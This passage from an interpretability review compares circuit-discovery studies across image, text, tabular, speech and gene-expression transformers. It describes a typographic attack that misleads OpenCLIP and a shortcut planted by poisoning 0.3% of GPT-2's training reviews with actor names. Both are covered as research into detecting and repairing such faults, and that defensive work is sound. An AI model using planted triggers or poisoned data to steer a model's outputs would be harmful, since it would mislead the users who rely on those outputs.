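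For each class, Vi-CD uses 128 images that the model classifies correctly, each paired with a copy in which background replaces the object. It removes edges as ACDC does, but measures the effect of each removal by the logit difference for the target class. The researchers set the threshold separately for each class so that the circuit keeps more than 80% of the model's performance.

On ViT-B, the circuits Vi-CD found kept nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or roughly 200. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and EAP did little better than removing edges at random. Mueller and colleagues ranked the methods in the opposite order on language models, possibly because their exact patching, unlike Vi-CD, did not remove edges as it went.

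Accuracy here is measured only on images of the target class, so a circuit that labeled every image "zebra" would score 100% on zebra images. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes and testing the result on images of both. They report that the merged circuits can tell the classes apart without further training.

The altered images also limit what the method can find. Each one keeps its original background, so an edge that carries only background information shows no difference and is left out of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the circuit then describes how the model recognises the object. But Vi-CD would not reveal the kind of error a user might most want to find, such as a model identifying zebras mainly by the savanna.

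Related classes had similar circuits. The circuits for two corgi breeds shared many more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, which resembled the circuits for rifles. An attribution map for a single photograph couldn't show these similarities between classes.

The circuits were less consistent from one search to the next. With 20 fresh samples of 128 images per class, two circuits for the same class typically had a Jaccard similarity (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either) of 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, two circuits of 200 edges would share about 165. Edges that start at attention heads were especially unstable, and most appeared in fewer than half of the searches. The researchers take the variation as a sign that the model contains several overlapping circuits for the same behaviour. However, similarity rose steadily as they increased the sample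 from 8 images to 128, so some of the variation probably comes from small samples.

### Steering the image model

Adding text to an image can make OpenCLIP misclassify it. For example, the model may classify a photograph of a dog as an orange if someone adds the word "orange" to it. Żukowska and colleagues searched for the circuit that carries this effect for 13 such words, using pairs of images with and without the text. They then tried to block the effect by steering, which means changing a model's internal vectors while it runs.

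For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its normalised outputs on the two kinds of image. This gives a direction $v$ that stands for the added text. When the model sees a new image, they subtract the part of the component's output $h$ that points along $v$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\right) v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $h$ is (3, 1) and $v$ is (1, 0), a strength of 1 gives (0, 1). If $h$ is (−3, 1), nothing changes, because the output doesn't point towards "text".

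| Added text | Accuracy on images without text | Accuracy on images with text | Model answers with the written word |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 39.1% → 2.8% |
| Many small words | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 39.4% → 1.6% |
| Words around the border | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 39.5% → 3.1% |

The last column is the least informative, despite looking the most impressive, because the researchers report results at the strength that reduces successful attacks by about 90%. The experiment measures how much ordinary accuracy falls at that strength. It fell by just over one percentage point for text inside the image and by seven for text around the border.

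The controls support the choice of circuit. Steering the same number of edges outside the circuit did not reduce successful attacks until the model's accuracy fell badly, and sometimes made the attacks more successful. Steering only in the early layers also helped. An attribution map would have shown that the writing affected the answer, but not where in the model to intervene. But as described, the method changes a sender's output rather than what one receiver gets from it, so its success supports the choice of components more than the choice of connections.

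A second experiment took circuits built for recognising three kinds of gun and used them on a different task, matching photographs with captions. In the benchmark, some captions contain added words for dangerous objects, and a vulnerable model matches these captions to harmless photographs. Steering the circuits' edges reduced these errors from 11.7% to about 5% without making it harder to find the right captions. But steering random edges reduced them to about 9%, so about two-fifths of the improvement did not depend on the right circuit.

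Żukowska and colleagues also say in their introduction that steering corrects confusions between similar classes. None of the experiments they report tests this.

### A shortcut in film reviews

The text study comes closest to the early-to-late link in the jet model, although its early component is not a head. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to label short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into 0.3% of the training reviews, using one name only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The model learned to rely on these names, which are unrelated to whether the reviewer liked the film. Averaged over four trained models, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "negative" name. On negative reviews, it fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive"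 name.

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect by comparing positive reviews containing the negative name with the same reviews containing a random name of the same gender and token count. They path-patched every component to the output and found that three heads in the last two layers mattered most, while no feed-forward block had a notable direct effect. These "label heads" attend more strongly to the planted name than to random names and push the answer towards its label.

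They then patched the outputs of earlier components only where those outputs feed into the label heads' values. Most of the effect came from feed-forward blocks, especially the first. They propose that early blocks retrieve what the model has learned about the name and write it at the name's position. The late heads then read it there and turn it into evidence for a label. This is value composition, with a feed-forward block in place of the early head. The heads' keys also mattered, and patching through them identified similar components.

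Eshuijs and colleagues tested how much of the shortcut this route carries by running the model on reviews with random names. They inserted the planted name's signal only from the first feed-forward block to the label heads, and from those heads to the output. On positive reviews, the planted name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the inserted signal lowered it by 11.0. On negative reviews, the name raised accuracy by 16.6 points, and the inserted signal raised it by 11.4. The circuit therefore carries more than half of the effect, but a substantial part takes other routes.

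The circuit also suggested a new attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution, or HTA. It selects the heads whose output strongly favours one label and gives each word a score:

$$\mathrm{HTA}(i) = \sum_{h} A^{h}_{T,i}\;\mathrm{LD}\!\left(W^{h}_{OV}\,x_i\right)$$

$A^{h}_{T,i}$ is head $h$'s attention weight on word $i$ from the final position $T$. $W^{h}_{OV}\,x_i$ is what the head would copy from that word, and LD is how much this favours one label over the other. For example, if a head gives a name an attention weight of 0.5 and the signal it would copy favours "negative" by 6, that head adds 3 to the name's score.

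Eshuijs and colleagues tested how well HTA and two standard methods separate planted names from random ones. LIME, which makes thousands of altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the results, had a similar AUC to HTA. But HTA left a wider gap between the two groups relative to their spread, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off in advance. HTA also needs only one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. Integrated gradients, the technique that EAP-IG borrows, did worse than either. One weakness of HTA is that it scores positions rather than words, so if the model combines information about a sentence at the final full stop, HTA will attribute the result to the full stop.

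Finally, they switched off the label heads. Accuracy on positive reviews with the negative name rose from 62.9% to 81.4%, almost the level for original names. On negative reviews with the positive name, it rose from 31.6% to 61.8%, still 11 points below the level for original names. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than a point.

This is the clearest repair in any of these studies. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the circuit with one name, and removing the heads also reduced the effect of the other. Ordinary attribution could have identified the names too, and a developer could then have masked them in the reviews, but removing the heads did not require a list of names. However, the researchers planted the shortcut themselves and knew what to look for. There is only a little evidence about natural shortcuts, such as HTA's high score for the rating "4/10" in an unaltered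 review. The researchers also warn that other heads may compensate for removed ones in more complicated cases.

### Tables and the problem of naming a head

TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer for tables of data. Given rows with known answers and a new row, it predicts the new row's answer without further training. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied the version that predicts numbers rather than classes. (This is a different Gupta from the one who led the study of misleading hints.) The model has 18 layers, each with three heads that move information between columns.

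The first task was to predict $y = ab + c$ from three columns. Removing head 2 in layer 0, the first layer, changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as removing head 0 or head 1 in any layer. But when the researchers patched clean outputs into a corrupted run, head 2 had its largest effect in layer 6. The two tests can give different results because a patch can restore only what the corruption removed.

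In the second task, the answer was the square of the sum of 50 columns. The largest ablation effect for head number 2 was now in layer 16, at 0.074, but removing the first-layer head still had an effect of 0.066, so it remained nearly as important as before. Gupta and colleagues tentatively suggest that the computation moved deeper because the task was more complex, but it would be more accurate to say that a second head became important.

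The paper describes "Head 2" as a single head for which ablation and patching peak at different layers. Unless the layers share weights, which the paper doesn't suggest, the heads numbered 2 in layers 0 and 16 are separate components, so the result describes two heads.

In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 were equally selective about which columns they attended to, so an attention map alone would have made them look equally important. But removing head 0 had almost no effect.

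Gupta and colleagues had trouble with the gap between clean and corrupted results, as in the jet study. On the second task, replacing columns with random noise changed the average prediction by only about −0.05, and the apparent peaks moved when they changed the random seed. They then added a constant to ten columns instead, which gave a gap of −1.81, but patching the most influential heads numbered 1 and 2 moved the prediction away from its clean value.

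They then tried to steer the model by adding a direction that should make it treat $a$ and $b$ as multiplied. This had no effect on new rows at any strength. They argue that TabPFN works out the relationship afresh from the rows it receives and so has no fixed direction for "multiply". This is plausible, but they tried only one task and one way of computing the direction.

### A causal graph for spoken vowels

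The bachelor's thesis *Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks* (Kalnare, 2025) applied patching to a transformer that identifies which of nine men is speaking from recordings of Japanese vowels. The model has three layers of eight heads and receives 12 measurements at each of 25 time steps. It is correct on 97.6% of test recordings.

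The main analysis uses two recordings of the same speaker. The model classifies the first with near certainty but gives the true speaker a probability of only 0.11 for the second. Patching the output of one first-layer head from the first recording into the second raised this probability by 0.68, enough to correct the answer. Patching any one of four other heads in the same layer also corrected it.

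Kalnare next patched each head at each time step separately and drew the results as a graph, with arrows from time steps to heads and from heads to the speaker. The five strongest patches together raised the probability to 0.54. Adding the sixth lowered it to 0.48, although that patch had helped when applied alone. Ten patches together raised it to 0.74. Strong individual effects are therefore not enough to show that a set of components forms a circuit.

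In the graph, an arrow from time step 21 to a head means that the head's output at that step matters. The head computes that output from all the time steps, so the arrow doesn't show which ones it draws on. The arrows from heads to the speaker show total effects, because later layers recompute after each patch. The graph doesn't include a test of whether an early head feeds a late one.

The thesis compares patching with attribution methods in principle, noting that SHAP and LIME can identify important time steps but not the components that use them. It does not test whether the graph predicts errors on other recordings, though it reports similar results for a second pair. The correction is also impractical because it requires a correctly classified recording of the same speaker, and choosing one requires already knowing who the speaker is.

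### When "regulatory" heads turn out not to matter

Geneformer is a transformer trained on the gene activity of millions of single cells. Biologists have treated strong attention weights between two genes as a sign that one may regulate the other. In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this practice against experiments that reduced one gene's activity at a time and recorded which other genes changed.

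For 280 such experiments, attention scores ranked the genes that changed above those that did not with an AUC of 0.704. Kendiukhov then ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs, and switched off different sets:

| Heads removed | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
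| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

Removing the 50 heads that looked most "regulatory" caused no statistically significant loss, while removing 20 random heads did. The score therefore doesn't depend on the heads whose attention looks most like biology. Without the random comparison, it might have seemed that no heads mattered. The differences are small, however, since removing the random heads lowered the AUC by only 0.007, when it had been 0.204 above chance.

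The odd result may also come from how the score was computed. It uses the attention weights, not the model's predictions, and Kendiukhov gives 0.704 as the AUC for attention in layer 13. If the ablation tests used that layer, removing heads in later layers could not have changed the score. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the feed-forward blocks in layers 13 to 15, left the AUC at exactly 0.704. Attention also matches known gene regulation best in the late layers, so most of the top-ranked heads may come too late to affect the score. By contrast, about 70% of heads drawn at random from the whole network would come before layer 13. This is an inference from the published figures. Comparing the top heads with random heads from the same layers would test it.

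Kendiukhov interprets the result as distributed redundancy, meaning that many heads share the work. The ablations don't establish this, because heads that play no part in a task can also be removed without loss. The result was less striking in a second model, scGPT, where removing the top 20 heads lowered a related score by 0.039, 0.046 and 0.101 in three tissues, compared with averages of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067 for random sets. The random sets varied so much that none of these differences is reliable. The "regulatory" heads in scGPT therefore seem to matter about as much as any others.

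The comparison with simple statistics is a stronger reason to doubt attention as evidence. The variation in a gene's activity between cells was a far better predictor than attention of whether the gene would change, with an AUC of 0.881. Three such statistics together reached 0.895, and adding attention scores did not improve this. To check that the method could detect a real link, Kendiukhov simulated cells with known regulatory pairs, in which the pair scores raised the AUC by about 0.5. Geneformer's attention recovers known pairs at rates above chance, so it does contain some information about regulation, but that information doesn't help with this prediction.

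### The studies compared

| Model and study | Unit | Direct path isolated? | Leave-one-out run? | Controls | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet classifier, Rai and Ganguly | Head | Not between the first and last layers | For one head of six | 200 random sets of six heads | Explaining the decision |
| ViT-B and OpenCLIP, Żukowska and colleagues | Connection | Yes, but only to a whole later layer | Only as part of the search | Random edges and edges outside the circuit | Resisting misleading text |
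| GPT-2 on reviews, Eshuijs and colleagues | Head or feed-forward block | Yes, from the first feed-forward block to late heads | No, late heads removed together | Random names of the same gender and length | Detecting and removing a shortcut |
| TabPFN-2.5, Gupta and colleagues | Head | No | No, single heads removed from the full model | A second task, and random steering directions | Steering, which failed |
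| Vowel classifier, Kalnare | Head at one time step | No | No | A second pair of recordings | Locating the source of an error |
| Geneformer and scGPT, Kendiukhov | Head | No | No, groups removed | Random heads, low-ranked heads and simple gene statistics | Testing a claim about attention |

### The case for small circuits

A proposed circuit can be tested by experiment. If late heads carry the effect of an actor's name, switching them off should remove that effect and leave other reviews alone. This came out largely as predicted, though the experiment could have ruined the classifier or changed nothing. In OpenCLIP, steering inside the circuit worked much better than steering outside it. Failed predictions are informative too. An attention map of Geneformer can look biologically convincing even if the score doesn't depend on the heads, and only removing the heads showed that it didn't.

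Circuits also let engineers repair a model by working on a small part of it. Retraining GPT-2 without the planted names would have required finding every affected review, while the repair involved only a few heads. A circuit is useful for this if it includes enough of the faulty route and little that the model needs for other things, even if it isn't unique or as small as possible.

But a successful repair is weaker evidence for a link between components, because switching off the label heads would have removed the shortcut wherever their information came from. Only the path patching is evidence that it came from the first feed-forward block.

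### The case that they describe one dataset, one measure and one unit

Vi-CD found somewhat different edges in each sample of images, even with the same model and class, and the edges from attention heads varied most. Repeated searches of Gemma also selected different heads. In TabPFN, the most important head changed when the task changed, and the graph for spoken vowels is based mainly on a single pair of recordings. A circuit found from one sample may therefore reflect that sample as much as the model.

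The choice of measure matters just as much, and it can cause problems that are not visible in the circuit itself. Vi-CD's accuracy measure does not penalise a circuit that gives every input the target label. Geneformer's ablations measured attention scores, which may explain why some removals had exactly no effect.

The choice of unit can hide part of the mechanism. If Eshuijs and colleagues had searched only among attention heads, as in the jet study, they would have found the late heads that read the name but missed the main source of the signal. Vi-CD includes feed-forward blocks but doesn't distinguish which late head reads a signal. A study has to keep the receiving heads separate to find a link between two heads, and include the feed-forward blocks to learn whether that link is the main route. In a model as small as the jet classifier, doing both adds only a few dozen connections to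 test.
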